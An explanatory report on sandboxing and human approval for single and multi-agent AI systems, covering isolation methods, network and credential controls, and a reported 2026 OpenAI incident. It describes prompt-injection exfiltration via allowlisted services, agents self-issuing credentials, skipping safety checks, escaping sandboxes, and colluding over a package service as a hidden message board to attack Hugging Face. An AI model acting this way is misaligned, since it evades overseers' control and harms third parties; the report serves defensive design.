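# Sandboxing and human approval in systems of many AI agents

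## Agents, sandboxes and approval steps

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, planning, acting through software tools and observing the results. Companies use agents to write code, process documents and answer customers, and control them mainly with sandboxes and approval steps. A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, networks, programs and credentials an agent can reach. An approval step holds an action until a person agrees to it.

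Sandboxing and human approval were developed for one agent working for one user. Companies now also run dozens or hundreds of agents that share services, pass work to one another and act faster than anyone can read. Whether the two controls still work in these systems depends largely on assumptions that nobody had to state for a single agent.

### From one agent to many

On its own, a language model only turns input into output. The harness, the software around the model, runs the model in a loop and turns its outputs into actions. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to repair a failing test. The model writes a command that opens the test file. The harness runs the command and adds the file's contents to the model's next input. The model then proposes an edit, the harness applies it and reruns the test, and this repeats until the test passes or the agent stops. *Risks and controls for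 multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for Australia's industry department, defines agents by this loop, because it lets the system change strategy in response to what happened. The framework uses "scaffold" for the software that gives the model particular tools or a memory, but this report uses "harness" for both. Because the model's actions pass through the harness, it is a natural place for a developer to put an approval step.

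A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents whose actions or outputs affect one another, whether or not anyone planned it. The agents can interact through messages, structured calls from one program to another, or a shared folder that they read and write. Ten agents that run side by side and share nothing are not a multi-agent system, but two of them become one if they are given the same folder. Running copies of the same agent count as separate agents because each has its own context. Reid and colleagues consulted firms about their practice as of mid-2026 and found that few had deliberately connected agents outside software development. But assistants that work for different employees can still interact through a shared document, calendar or codebase.

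When agents are deliberately connected, one usually directs others. The directing agent, called an orchestrator, assigns work to subagents, which are agents it starts or instructs to do part of a task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI that more than 100 experts helped guide, gives the example of a literature review in which a lead agent splits the question into parts and subagents research them in parallel.

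Systems differ in how much of this traffic passes through the orchestrator. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, offers several arrangements. Subagents work within a single session. In an "agent team", according to Anthropic's documentation, a lead session assigns tasks and combines the results, while its teammates each have their own context window (the text a model can consider at once) and message each other directly. A person who reads only the lead's conversation will therefore miss some of what the team is doing. Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* distinguishes the arrangements partly by how much attention the user wants to give the work: the user can stay in each conversation, hand tasks off and check back later, or have Claude coordinate the workers.

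### How the two controls fit together

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has separate settings for sandboxing and approval. OpenAI's documentation page *Sandbox* describes the sandbox as the technical boundary and the approval policy as the rule for when the agent must stop and ask before crossing it. The boundary also applies to programs that Codex starts, such as package managers and test runners.

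Codex users set the sandbox mode and the approval policy separately. The common sandbox modes are read-only access, write access within a workspace, and full access. Codex can ask for approval before any command outside a trusted set, ask only when it needs to leave the sandbox, or never ask. If an agent has write access within the workspace and must ask before leaving the sandbox, it can do routine work unattended and stop for approval when it needs more access. Giving an agent full access and setting it never to ask removes both controls.

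Asking for approval only when an agent's action would cross the sandbox boundary leaves people with far fewer actions to review. In an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 agent actions stayed inside the sandbox, and only the other 720 would have needed a person's approval under the manual setting. However, the boundary also determines which actions people review. If an administrator draws it too wide, the extra actions go ahead without a request for approval. Both controls then fail together, which is easy to miss if one thinks of them as independent layers.

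A sandbox does not check whether an action is a good idea. An agent with permission to edit a workspace can also ruin the work in it. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of agent research, the question that remains open for a sandbox around software tools is whether a valid call did what the user wanted. A person at an approval step can in principle answer that, provided the request shows enough of what the agent is about to do.

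### What the International AI Safety Report concludes

Bengio and colleagues place both controls among the safeguards that apply while a system is running, as opposed to those that developers build into a model during training. They call sandboxing an effective way to limit the harm an agent can do. Stopping an agent from posting to the internet or editing a computer's files, for instance, can prevent harm from actions that nobody expected, and it makes the agent much easier to oversee. The limit they see is one of usefulness. Some jobs require an agent to act directly in the world, and a sandbox strict enough to rule out harm would rule out the job as well. (They also write of sandboxes in which a deployer tries out a system before wider release. That is a test environment, a different use of the same idea.)

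They are less favourable about human oversight. They consider it essential in some safety-critical applications and important wherever a wrong decision can do significant harm, as in finance, healthcare or policing, but often impractical. Some decisions happen too quickly for a person to take part. People also make errors, which can compound the system's, and they tend towards automation bias, trusting an automated system more than it deserves. An approval step can therefore be in use and still stop very little.

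These judgements are qualitative and mostly concern a single system with someone watching it. Bengio and colleagues warn that errors can spread between agents, and that agents built on the same model or using the same tools may fail in the same way at the same time. In February 2026 they still described the evidence for such failures in deployed systems as limited. Because safeguards are imperfect, they generally recommend defence in depth, which means using several independent layers so that one can fail without disaster. Keeping the layers independent is difficult because an approval policy can depend closely on a sandbox.

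### Approving actions and supervising agents

The phrase "human in the loop" covers several jobs. Bengio and colleagues define it narrowly, as people reviewing and approving actions before the system executes them. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* uses it more broadly, for a person who may approve a plan, confirm a transaction, watch a stream of activity, intervene, inspect the finished product or investigate an incident. People can catch different mistakes in each job. For example, someone who approves only a high-level plan cannot notice a wrong value in one of the commands that later carry it out.

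The most important distinction for designing controls is between approval, where a person must agree to each action before the agent takes it, and supervision, where a person watches the agent work and interrupts when something looks wrong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats approving every action as impossible once agents carry out long chains of actions. It recommends requiring approval at selected points, depending on how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is, along with monitoring, batch review and AI-assisted oversight.

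Users of coding agents have been moving, of their own accord, from approving each action towards supervising the agent as it works. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives figures for Claude Code, which by default requires approval of each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on automatic approval of all actions in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was above 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy, in which experienced users let the agent run and step in when it goes wrong.

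That reading is plausible, but an interruption rate doesn't measure how many of the actions that should have been interrupted were. The data also come from one company's product, which people use overwhelmingly for software engineering, where mistakes tend to surface quickly. In other work, mistakes may go unnoticed for longer.

Supervision also works better for actions that someone can undo. If a person hears of an irreversible action only after the agent has taken it, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls the exchange "notification rather than control". In a sample of tool calls studied by Anthropic, a model classified only 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic could not inspect the underlying data by hand.

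*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that some oversight has to happen while an agent runs, even if a company tests it thoroughly beforehand and checks the results afterwards. Nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions open to a flexible agent, and a review of outputs misses some kinds of error.

### Five assumptions from the single-agent case

Sandboxing and human approval both rely on five conditions that hold when a programmer works with one coding agent in one window.

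1. There is one actor. A sandbox blocks the agent's actions one at a time, and a person approves them one at a time, so both work best when a harmful outcome has a harmful action behind it. With several agents, harm can result from many actions that were each reasonable, which Reid and colleagues call diffuse causation.
2. There is one boundary around it. Whatever the agent can touch lies inside the sandbox, and everything else is out of reach. Two agents in separate sandboxes can still affect each other through a shared service, meaning anything that several agents can read or write, such as a file store, a package server or a common memory.
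3. There is one principal, the person or organisation on whose authority the agent acts, and the instructions are known. The programmer wrote the task and can tell whether a request fits it. A subagent gets its task from another agent, and Reid and colleagues warn that agents tend to treat such requests as authorised.
4. The pace is one a person can follow. Every added agent adds actions, while the reviewer reads no faster than before.
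5. The record is in one place. A single agent leaves a single trace, the record of what it read, reasoned, did and sent. Several agents scatter theirs, and the reason for an action may lie on the far side of a handoff, the passing of a task or result from one agent to another.

Even a single agent can strain some of these. In prompt injection, an agent reads text on a web page or in a file and wrongly treats it as an instruction from its principal, which undermines the third. A fast agent on a long task can also do more than its reader can keep up with. Adding agents makes both problems worse, because a planted instruction can spread from one agent to another and the volume of activity grows with the number of agents.

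Large organisations already coordinate many fallible people, and Reid and colleagues accept that some of their methods carry over to systems of agents. These are narrow permissions, audit trails and the rule that nobody may both propose and approve an important action. But they also identify differences that the old methods don't cover. A failure can spread through a system of agents before a person has time to intervene. Many agents may start from one specification, so that a single flaw appears in all of them at once, which doesn't happen among employees who think independently. Dismissal and legal liability, which deter people, don't deter agents.

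Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively, including by overriding their output. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that this is easy to picture when one system presents one result to one reviewer, but much harder to define for a chain of agents that delegate to each other, when no person sees the intermediate outputs. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that even the traditional fallbacks, an emergency stop and a rollback, may not work on agents that take irreversible actions. The Singapore Consensus holds whoever operates the orchestration layer responsible for such a chain, even where parts of it belong to other organisations.

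### An example with 200 agents

A hypothetical company runs 200 coding agents that each take 60 actions an hour, or 12,000 an hour in total. The agents work on the same code and fetch software from the same package server, and some of them start other agents.

The figures are made up, but the fleet's size is realistic. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes a feature that runs tens to hundreds of subagents in parallel within one session, so a single engineer could be running the whole fleet.

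If the company required approval of every action, its staff would have to decide on more than three a second. If it required approval only for actions that cross the sandbox boundary, and the proportion in OpenAI's snapshot applied, about 7% of actions would still need a person's decision. That is 864 requests an hour, or roughly one every four seconds. The company could reduce that number by widening the sandbox, but more actions would then go through without anyone looking at them.

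## Building a sandbox for one agent

A company needs a sandbox that works for one agent before it can decide how to keep 200 apart. Whoever builds the sandbox has to decide where the agent's code runs, which files the agent can read and change, which network destinations it can reach, where to keep its credentials, and whether the harness runs inside or outside the sandbox.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why a sandbox must limit both file access and network access. An agent with an open network connection can send out any file it can read, and an agent that can change any file can alter the system around it to gain network access.

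### Where the agent's code runs

To open a file or a network connection, a program has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Isolation methods differ mainly in whether the agent's code makes these calls to the same kernel as everything else on the machine.

In a process sandbox, the kernel applies extra rules to one program and to everything that program starts. macOS has a built-in framework for this called Seatbelt, and a common tool on Linux is bubblewrap. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains why these rules belong in the operating system and not only in the harness. The harness can check a command before running it but can't control other programs that the command then starts, and attackers often use a permitted tool to reach a forbidden one.

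A container gives the agent's code its own view of files, processes and network, but still uses the host's kernel. How well it protects the host depends on its settings. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* shows a hardened container that runs without administrator privileges, has a read-only main filesystem, caps memory and the number of processes, and has no network connection except a channel to a proxy that forwards permitted traffic. The shared kernel remains a weakness. *Tracekit Box* (2026), which describes a sandbox for agents, points out that a kernel bug that affects one container affects all of them. The tool gVisor reduces this risk by handling most system calls in a substitute kernel, which runs as an ordinary program between the container and the host's kernel.

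A virtual machine has its own kernel. Code that takes over that kernel still has to get past the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine. Firecracker, a hypervisor for small virtual machines known as microVMs, leaves out most of the simulated hardware, which speeds up booting and gives attackers less to target.

| Isolation | What the agent's code shares with the host | Cost, from Anthropic's guide |
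|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | The kernel | Very low overhead, simple to run |
| Hardened container | The kernel | Low overhead, needs careful settings |
| Container with gVisor | Limited access to the kernel | Almost nothing for pure computation; simple system calls about 2 times slower; heavy opening and closing of files up to 10–200 times slower |
| Virtual machine | Hardware and hypervisor | High overhead in general, but Firecracker can boot in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 MiB of memory |

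Developers disagree about whether virtual machines are too slow. Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland (2026) explain in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* that they rejected virtual machines for the macOS version of Cursor, a coding tool, because of the startup delay and memory use. *Sandlock* (2026), which proposes a lighter process sandbox, argues that containers and microVMs can add too much overhead for a command that runs for 50 milliseconds. NVIDIA considers the overhead often small compared with the time a model takes to respond.

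The delay from using virtual machines depends on how often they have to start. At Firecracker's speed, one of the 200 agents in the example would lose at most 7.5 seconds an hour if it took 60 actions an hour and booted a new machine for each. A harness that runs thousands of very short commands would lose far more time, since booting could take over twice as long as each command. Starting one machine per job, as *Tracekit Box* does, avoids most of the delay. A virtual machine is not automatically the safer choice, because its security depends heavily on the quality of the hypervisor and the simulated devices.

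A sandbox only restricts what runs inside it, which may be less than the user assumes. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands, the text commands an agent uses to run programs. The tools that read and edit files, hooks (commands that run automatically at set moments) and local MCP servers (which connect the agent to other software) all run outside it. To restrict these too, a user must run the whole Claude Code process in a container, a virtual machine or a wider process sandbox.

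The built-in sandbox is also off by default. If a user turns it on and it can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it unless someone has changed a setting. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agents with AI Workbench* warns that some agent sandboxes silently fail this way inside containers. Users can test the sandbox by asking the agent to do something harmless that should be blocked and checking that the attempt fails.

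### Which files the agent can read and change

Most sandboxes let the agent write only in its workspace and in a folder for temporary files. They tend to restrict reading less. By default, a command in Claude Code's sandbox can read almost the whole disk, including files that hold credentials, until the user lists what to hide. NVIDIA likewise treats limits on writing as mandatory and limits on reading only as recommended. Restricting writing more than reading is reasonable while the agent has no network access, since it has nowhere to send what it reads, but this becomes harder to defend with each network destination an administrator allows.

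Configuration files need stricter rules than other files, even inside the workspace. Some contain commands that another program will run later, often outside the sandbox, so an agent that can edit them can escape without breaking the sandbox. NVIDIA wants only the user to change such files, by hand, with no option to approve a change the agent proposes.

A project can also arrive with harmful settings. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, describes three vulnerabilities of this kind that outsiders reported between mid-2025 and January 2026. In each, Claude Code processed material from a project before the user had said whether to trust the project. Anthropic fixed them by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer.

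An administrator has several choices between read-only access and full control. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, has a mode in which the agent can edit files but not delete them. An overlay filesystem stores the agent's changes in a separate layer, so a person can inspect them before applying or discarding them. NVIDIA also recommends destroying sandboxes after each task or rebuilding them on a schedule, because a long-lived sandbox accumulates old code and credentials that an attacker could use.

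### Which network destinations it can reach

The usual egress control blocks all outbound connections by default. The sandbox has no direct route to the network, and a proxy outside it forwards connections only to destinations on an allowlist. In Claude Code's sandbox, programs that can't use the proxy, including most database drivers, fail to connect.

Denying network connections by default makes an agent harder to attack. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes six months of agent testing by the company's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses. When an agent had narrow network limits, the testers couldn't connect to its machine and had to work through the agent, which was slower and less reliable. They could often still get credentials by persuading the agent to reveal them in the chat, which the sandbox's network limits don't cover.

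An agent can also leak data with no attacker involved. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent investigates and repairs faults in cloud services. In one incident, it had to interpret a screenshot but had no tool for reading images, so it uploaded the screenshot to a free public service that extracts text. The network allowed the upload even though the agent's instructions prohibited it. The screenshot was only a test image, but it could have contained a customer's data.

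Allowlists differ in how closely they check a connection. By default, Claude Code's proxy checks only the hostname that a program supplies and doesn't decrypt the traffic, so code inside the sandbox may be able to disguise where it is connecting. A proxy that decrypts traffic can check more but takes more work to set up. *Sandlock* favours rules about the type of request and the part of a site it addresses, which could let an agent download from a site but not upload to it.

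### Where to keep its credentials

An agent needs a password or token to save code to a company's repository or query its database. Developers of ordinary software often put these credentials in the program's environment, a set of values that the program can read when it runs. NVIDIA considers this reasonable when only the developer's own code runs there. But an agent that can run commands can also read those values, so someone who manipulates the agent can obtain them.

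Alternatively, the agent can use a credential without holding it. The agent sends a request with no credential, or with a meaningless placeholder, and a proxy outside the sandbox adds the real one. In *Tracekit Box*, the proxy adds the credential only for exact destinations and only in one part of the request. It blocks the placeholder and the real value anywhere else in traffic it can read, and removes the real value from replies.

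Microsoft ties each placeholder to a single tool call, destination and operation, and the placeholder stops working after one use. If the agent has permission to update one branch of a code repository, the placeholder won't work for another repository or for changing the first one's settings. These limits matter because a proxy only prevents theft of the credential, and an agent under someone else's influence can still misuse it through the proxy in any way its permissions allow.

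A proxy also can't keep out secrets that arrive as data. Microsoft's agent once found a password-like credential in a customer's code. It repeated the credential in its summary of the investigation and stored a copy in its memory, along with a reminder not to use it. This left the secret in two places that nobody would think to check when replacing it. Microsoft is piloting a filter that removes secrets from tool results before the model reads them.

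### Whether the harness sits inside or outside

If the harness runs in the same environment as the commands the model writes, those commands may be able to reach the harness's credentials and rules. In an early test at Microsoft, an agent's temporary access to a code-hosting site expired. The agent worked out from the harness's files how to request new access, asked a researcher to complete the login, and stored the resulting credentials for later, although the harness was supposed to decide what access the agent had. Microsoft argues that better checks inside the harness wouldn't have helped, since code running beside a check can change it or switch it off.

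OpenAI's developer guide *Sandbox Agents* describes keeping the harness separate from the sandbox. The harness runs on trusted infrastructure with the approvals, the audit logs and the state needed to resume work, while the sandbox runs commands with narrow credentials. OpenAI considers running the harness inside the sandbox convenient for prototypes. It released this design in April 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI updates Agents SDK, adds sandbox for safer code execution* (2026).

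Separation also has practical benefits. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that at first kept everything in one container. If the container failed, the session was lost, and every session had to wait for a container even if it never ran a command. After Anthropic moved the harness out of the container, the median wait for a first response fell by about 60%, and the 95th-percentile wait fell by more than 90%.

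A harness outside the sandbox may be able to run commands without it. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to apply it to each command. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injected instruction or a tired user's click can lead that process to run a command unsandboxed. Administrators can remove this option, and an outside harness should not have it without a good reason.

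### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic combined these choices differently in three products, mainly because of who uses them and where the code runs.

On claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, Claude can write and run code in a container that uses gVisor, runs on Anthropic's servers and keeps its files for one session. Nothing runs on the user's computer, so the main danger is that code from one customer reaches Anthropic's systems or another customer's data. The potential damage is small, but Claude can do only a limited range of work because it has no lasting workspace and can't reach the user's files.

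Claude Code runs on the user's machine and needs access to its files and programs. At launch, it could read files freely but needed the user's approval to write files, run shell commands or access the network. This approach relied on the typical user being a developer who could judge a command. Within weeks, users were paying less attention to the permission prompts, so Anthropic added a process sandbox that allows writing in the workspace and blocks network access by default. The number of permission prompts fell by 84%.

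That figure first appeared in *Beyond permission prompts*, which attributes it to internal usage, so it describes how Anthropic's own staff work. It measures interruptions rather than harm, and it doesn't show how many of the missing prompts concerned actions that a careful reader would have refused. Haugland and colleagues found a smaller effect at Cursor, where sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. The two companies measured different things, but at both, sandboxing replaced a large share of the requests.

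Claude Cowork also runs on the user's computer, but its users may never have used a shell command and can't be expected to judge one, so Anthropic put the agent in a full virtual machine. The virtual machine contains only the folder the user selects and a folder of Claude's settings. Credentials stay outside it, in the computer's own password store, and the virtual machine gets a limited token for each session.

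At first the harness also ran inside the virtual machine. If the machine failed to start, the whole product was unusable, so Anthropic moved the harness out and left code execution inside. It also moved out local MCP servers, which were hard to audit inside the machine and sometimes needed programs on the host. Anthropic considers the loss of security from moving the harness minimal, because the virtual machine still restricts the code the agent runs. Moving the MCP servers gives up more security, since administrators now have to decide which servers to trust, as they would with any other software.

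Anthropic concludes that the less able a user is to oversee an agent, the stronger the agent's isolation should be. But even technically skilled users can miss a harmful instruction. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like a routine task but included a step that sent credentials to an outside address. Claude carried out that step in 24 of 25 repeated runs. Its safeguards had nothing unusual to detect because the instruction came from the user. Limiting the files and network destinations Claude could access would have prevented the leak.

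### What NVIDIA and Microsoft recommend

NVIDIA makes three controls mandatory for coding agents: blocking network access to arbitrary sites, blocking writes outside the workspace, and blocking changes to configuration files wherever they are. Together, it says, they stop the simple attacks its red team has seen in practice. The recommended controls deal with what remains:

- stop the agent from reading files outside the workspace;
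- put the entire coding tool in the sandbox, including hooks and MCP servers;
- give the sandbox its own kernel;
- supply only the credentials that the current task needs;
- clear out or rebuild the sandbox regularly;
- ask for a new approval every time an action would break the isolation rules.

Products don't always follow the last of these. When a command in Claude Code's sandbox needs a new network destination, the user can allow it for the rest of the session or permanently. NVIDIA rejects saved approvals because an attacker can later exploit a permission that someone gave for a legitimate reason. But asking every time means more requests, which worsens approval fatigue. NVIDIA's solution is to make such requests rare. A company bans access to the most sensitive files, and users can't override the ban. It then lets the agent work freely in its workspace and lists a few specific exceptions.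 Any other action needs a person's approval.

NVIDIA's division between mandatory and recommended controls suits an agent on a developer's machine, with the developer nearby. Microsoft's agent can start work with nobody in the chat and can access live services. The controls that NVIDIA only recommends became central in that setting. Microsoft gives each agent its own microVM and keeps real credentials out of it.

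The incidents with the screenshot, the saved secret and the self-issued login led Microsoft to this design. None of them involved an attacker. Each time, the agent was trying to finish its job and its environment permitted a harmful way of doing so. Microsoft concludes that "the environment is the policy". Instructions can't guarantee what an agent does, and an agent may bypass any control it can inspect or influence, so the rules have to operate somewhere it has no access. NVIDIA's red team, working as attackers, reached the same view after routinely defeating defences that consisted of instructions to the model.

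### Three ways a working sandbox falls short

A sandbox can enforce every rule correctly and still let data out. Claude Cowork has to contact Anthropic's service to work, so that service was on its allowlist. An outside researcher showed Anthropic that hidden instructions in a workspace file could make Claude upload other workspace files to an attacker's account at the same service. The proxy let the files through because their destination was on the allowlist.

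Anthropic, which had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, now describes it as a grant of capability, because allowing a destination allows every function available there. The proxy now accepts only requests that carry the session's own token. Anyone writing an allowlist should therefore ask what a program could do at each address, including whether it could store data under someone else's account. An allowed service may also have flaws. According to GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026), an OpenAI model under internal evaluation reached the open internet through the one service on its sandbox's allowlist. OpenAI disclosed the escape in July 2026.

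Isolation also hides the agent's activity from security staff. Many companies install monitoring software on employees' computers to detect signs of an attack. With Claude Cowork, that software can detect the virtual machine but can't inspect what happens inside it. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring. If an agent has followed an injected instruction, the logs may show only a successful, authorised request. A process sandbox hides less because its programs still run as ordinary processes on the host. A company that chooses stronger isolation should plan from the start how to monitor activity inside it, for instance by inspecting traffic at the proxy.

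Finally, the parts that a company builds itself tend to be the ones that fail. Across Anthropic's products, the hypervisor, gVisor and the kernel's system call filter held up, but the custom proxy for Claude Cowork's allowlist did not. Unlike a new proxy, mature components have survived years of attacks by skilled people. Microsoft recently found a similar failure in its own rules, which blocked an action through one tool but left it available through another.

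These are only a few incidents at two companies, and mature software also has flaws. NVIDIA counts kernel vulnerabilities among the risks that remain even with its mandatory controls. Some custom work is also hard to avoid, because allowlists and credential rules have to fit the agent's job. But several established proxies can already add credentials to requests, so a company can start from one of them and focus its testing on whatever it adds.

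### The cost in usefulness

Tight sandboxes get in the way of ordinary work. Haugland and colleagues found that many commands need unexpected privileges, even for basic steps in building or testing software. In their early tests, agents kept retrying blocked commands without asking for more access. The agents did better once the harness showed them which restriction had caused the failure.

Some tools don't work in a sandbox at all. Docker, which developers use to run containers, is incompatible with Claude Code's sandbox, and one common way of connecting to a code repository is incompatible with it on macOS. Users can exempt a tool, but it then runs with their full access. If the agent can edit a file that the exempt tool acts on, the agent has a way out of the sandbox. A strict policy with a long list of exemptions may therefore protect less than a looser one that needs few.

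Many users avoid the trouble by not using a sandbox. In February 2026, a third of requests to Cursor on supported systems ran in one. *SideKernel* (2026) reports, on anecdotal evidence, that most users of coding agents don't use a sandbox.

A sandbox restricts an agent, but it also lets the agent work for longer without stopping, because an agent that can't do much damage needs less supervision. Anthropic advises people who turn off permission prompts to run Claude Code only inside a container, a virtual machine or a sandbox around the whole process, and provides an example container for unattended work. Microsoft argues that if a person has to approve every meaningful action, that person is still operating the system "one click at a time", and the agent has saved little work.

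This is convincing for tasks that an agent can complete inside the boundary, such as repairing code in a workspace, but much weaker when the job is to change something outside it. In another of Microsoft's incidents, an agent had instructions to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks. The logging service became unavailable after the third check, and the agent shut a machine down anyway because the situation resembled one where doing so had been safe. The agent used access it was supposed to have, without stealing credentials or sending data out, so a tighter sandbox could have prevented the mistake only by stopping the agent from doing its job. Microsoft now requires a person to approve every change the agent makes to live systems.

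## Keeping many agents apart when they share services

A company with 200 agents has to decide how to divide them among sandboxes. It can give each agent, task, principal or team its own sandbox. Whatever it chooses, it also has to deal with the services the agents still share.

### Choosing what to isolate

Anthropic splits the risk of a deployment into how likely a failure is and how much damage the failure could do. It calls the potential damage the blast radius. Choosing what to isolate mainly affects this damage.

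| One sandbox for each | What agents can still share | Main cost | How far one failure spreads inside the sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Only services outside the sandboxes | Many sets of rules to maintain; agents on one job must send each other files | One agent, including its later tasks if the sandbox keeps old files |
| Task | The task's files, if several agents work on it, and outside services | A new sandbox to start for every task; results need a lasting home elsewhere | One task |
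| Principal | Files, memory and credentials for all of that principal's work | Awkward for jobs that serve two principals | Everything the agents do for that principal |
| Team | Everything the team uses | Little | Every agent in the team |

Saving computing resources is rarely a good reason to put agents in the same sandbox. Firecracker's stated overhead is less than 5 MiB of memory per virtual machine, so 200 machines would add at most about 1 GB to what the agents' own programs use. The larger burden is writing rules for each sandbox and moving files between sandboxes.

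Perot and Chen (2026), in *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, give each of three agents its own gVisor sandbox and its own set of capabilities. The agents share a chat server and a model service, which also run in gVisor sandboxes. Sandboxing the chat server protects the host if someone takes over the server, but its messages still reach the other agents, because in this design the server exists to pass messages between agents.

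If the company deletes each task's sandbox afterwards, as NVIDIA suggests, the agents have to save their results outside it, in a file store or code repository. That store then links each task to later ones.

An accounting firm would probably isolate agents by principal, so that agents working for different clients never share files. A team sandbox suits agents that repair the same program, since they would otherwise spend much of their time copying code back and forth. But if any agent in the sandbox reads web pages or outside email and follows an instruction injected there, it can reach the whole team's files.

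A company can also combine these options. A reasonable default is to create a new sandbox for each task and never share it between principals. The sandbox holds all the agents on the task except those that read outside material, which each get their own sandbox.

### Why separate sandboxes don't separate agents

Two agents in separate virtual machines can still communicate if both are allowed to upload to and download from the same package server. One agent can upload a file and the other can read it, even when both sandboxes enforce their rules correctly.

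More generally, A can influence B if A can write to anything that B reads. If B can influence C in the same way, a failure in A can reach C, even if A and C share no service. How far a failure spreads therefore depends on these chains as well as on the size of each sandbox. If the company puts its 200 agents into ten team sandboxes of 20, a failure inside one sandbox can reach 20 agents. If all ten teams share a package server that they can write to, a failure can reach all 200, even if the teams run in virtual machines instead of containers.

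A chain can include other software, such as a build system that takes code from one agent, runs it and makes the result available to others. SC Media's *AI agents need boundaries they can’t override* therefore argues that the boundary must include every system that can receive, trust or act on an agent's output. It draws on seven case studies of coding tools whose intended boundaries failed because restricted agents interacted with trusted software outside their sandboxes.

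### OpenAI's incident in summer 2026

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts how agents turned an internal package service into a message board. OpenAI was training and testing research models, and it allowed some agents to work together but intended most to work alone. Many had no internet access but could install software through that one service.

On 12 May, an agent posted the first message, a note asking others for a missing file. Over the following weeks agents exchanged discoveries and credentials, and some reached the internet and other organisations' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research investigated independently. According to their figures, reported in TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*, 1,200 agents communicated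 on the board and together posted about 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents went on to attack Hugging Face.

OpenAI had several chances to notice the agents' activity. An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who led the response in July did not know what this meant. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents' activity brought the package service down. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to delete the messages, and resumed testing. By 8 July the agents had a new message board. Another alert on 19 July led to a wider investigation, and on 20 July OpenAI connected the activity to the intrusion that Hugging Face had made public four days earlier.

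The design wrongly assumed that a single boundary around each agent contained everything the agent could affect. OpenAI had taken the sandboxes themselves seriously. In a talk on 1 July, described by the technology news site The Stack, one of its engineers explained why the company uses microVMs and why security has to come before speed. But the package service was outside the microVMs and connected them. Deleting the messages helped only briefly, because agents could still write to places that other agents could read.

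The board also undermined the assumption of a single actor. Agents could pick up where others had stopped, so the group could do more than any one agent. They also influenced each other's judgement. One agent held back from an action it considered unauthorised, then went ahead after another agent posted an approval it had no authority to give. Other agents read the board and refused to take part.

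OpenAI has since begun moving code written by models into more isolated sandboxes, and has separated risky workloads further from the internet. It designed the new network controls so that an attacker who takes over one workload or supporting service can't reach the internet or other internal networks. It is also automating tests of these boundaries against simulated attacks, and has introduced rules for alerts and for pausing a run.

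In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes on his weblog, Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, suggests that email, Slack and shared documents could play the same role for personal agents that the package service played for OpenAI's test agents. The result would have the ingredients of a worm (a program that spreads by copying itself), namely text that takes over an agent and an agent that carries the text to the next one. OpenAI has published evidence that models will pass on such text, but as of September 2026 Green knew of no case outside research.

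### Checking the shared services

A company can look for such links before it starts its agents.

1. List every service that two agents can both reach.
2. For each service, decide whether those agents should be in contact through it.
3. If they shouldn't, split the service or make it read-only.
4. If they should, log every change and which agent made it.

Allowlists and credentials are a better starting point for the list of shared services than a system diagram, because they show what agents can use as well as what somebody meant them to use. Rapid7, a security company, counts package mirrors, build systems, internal software stores, sandbox harnesses and test infrastructure as part of the boundary when they sit between a capable agent and the internet. For agents in an office, the list should also include calendars, chat channels and any shared memory.

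People often want agents to communicate with each other. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind gave 100 agents 71 mathematics problems, along with a public bulletin board, private messages and a shared library of successful solutions. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face hosts spaces where people can send their agents to coordinate on a message board. These boards serve a similar purpose to the one at OpenAI, but they were provided deliberately, by people who therefore knew the boards needed monitoring.

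A company can split a service by giving each group of agents its own copy, or its own area of a shared copy with its own credentials. Separate copies take more storage and upkeep, but they are safer because separate areas rely on one program to keep the groups apart.

Agents can fetch things from a read-only service, but only someone else can add them. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that OpenAI's agents didn't need access to a caching proxy, because they could have asked people or other agents to put software packages in a read-only location. An agent then has to wait when it needs something new, though one addition serves all 200 agents. If another agent adds the packages, it belongs on the list too, since every agent can send it requests. The restriction has to cover labels and comments as well as files, or agents can still leave notes for each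 other.

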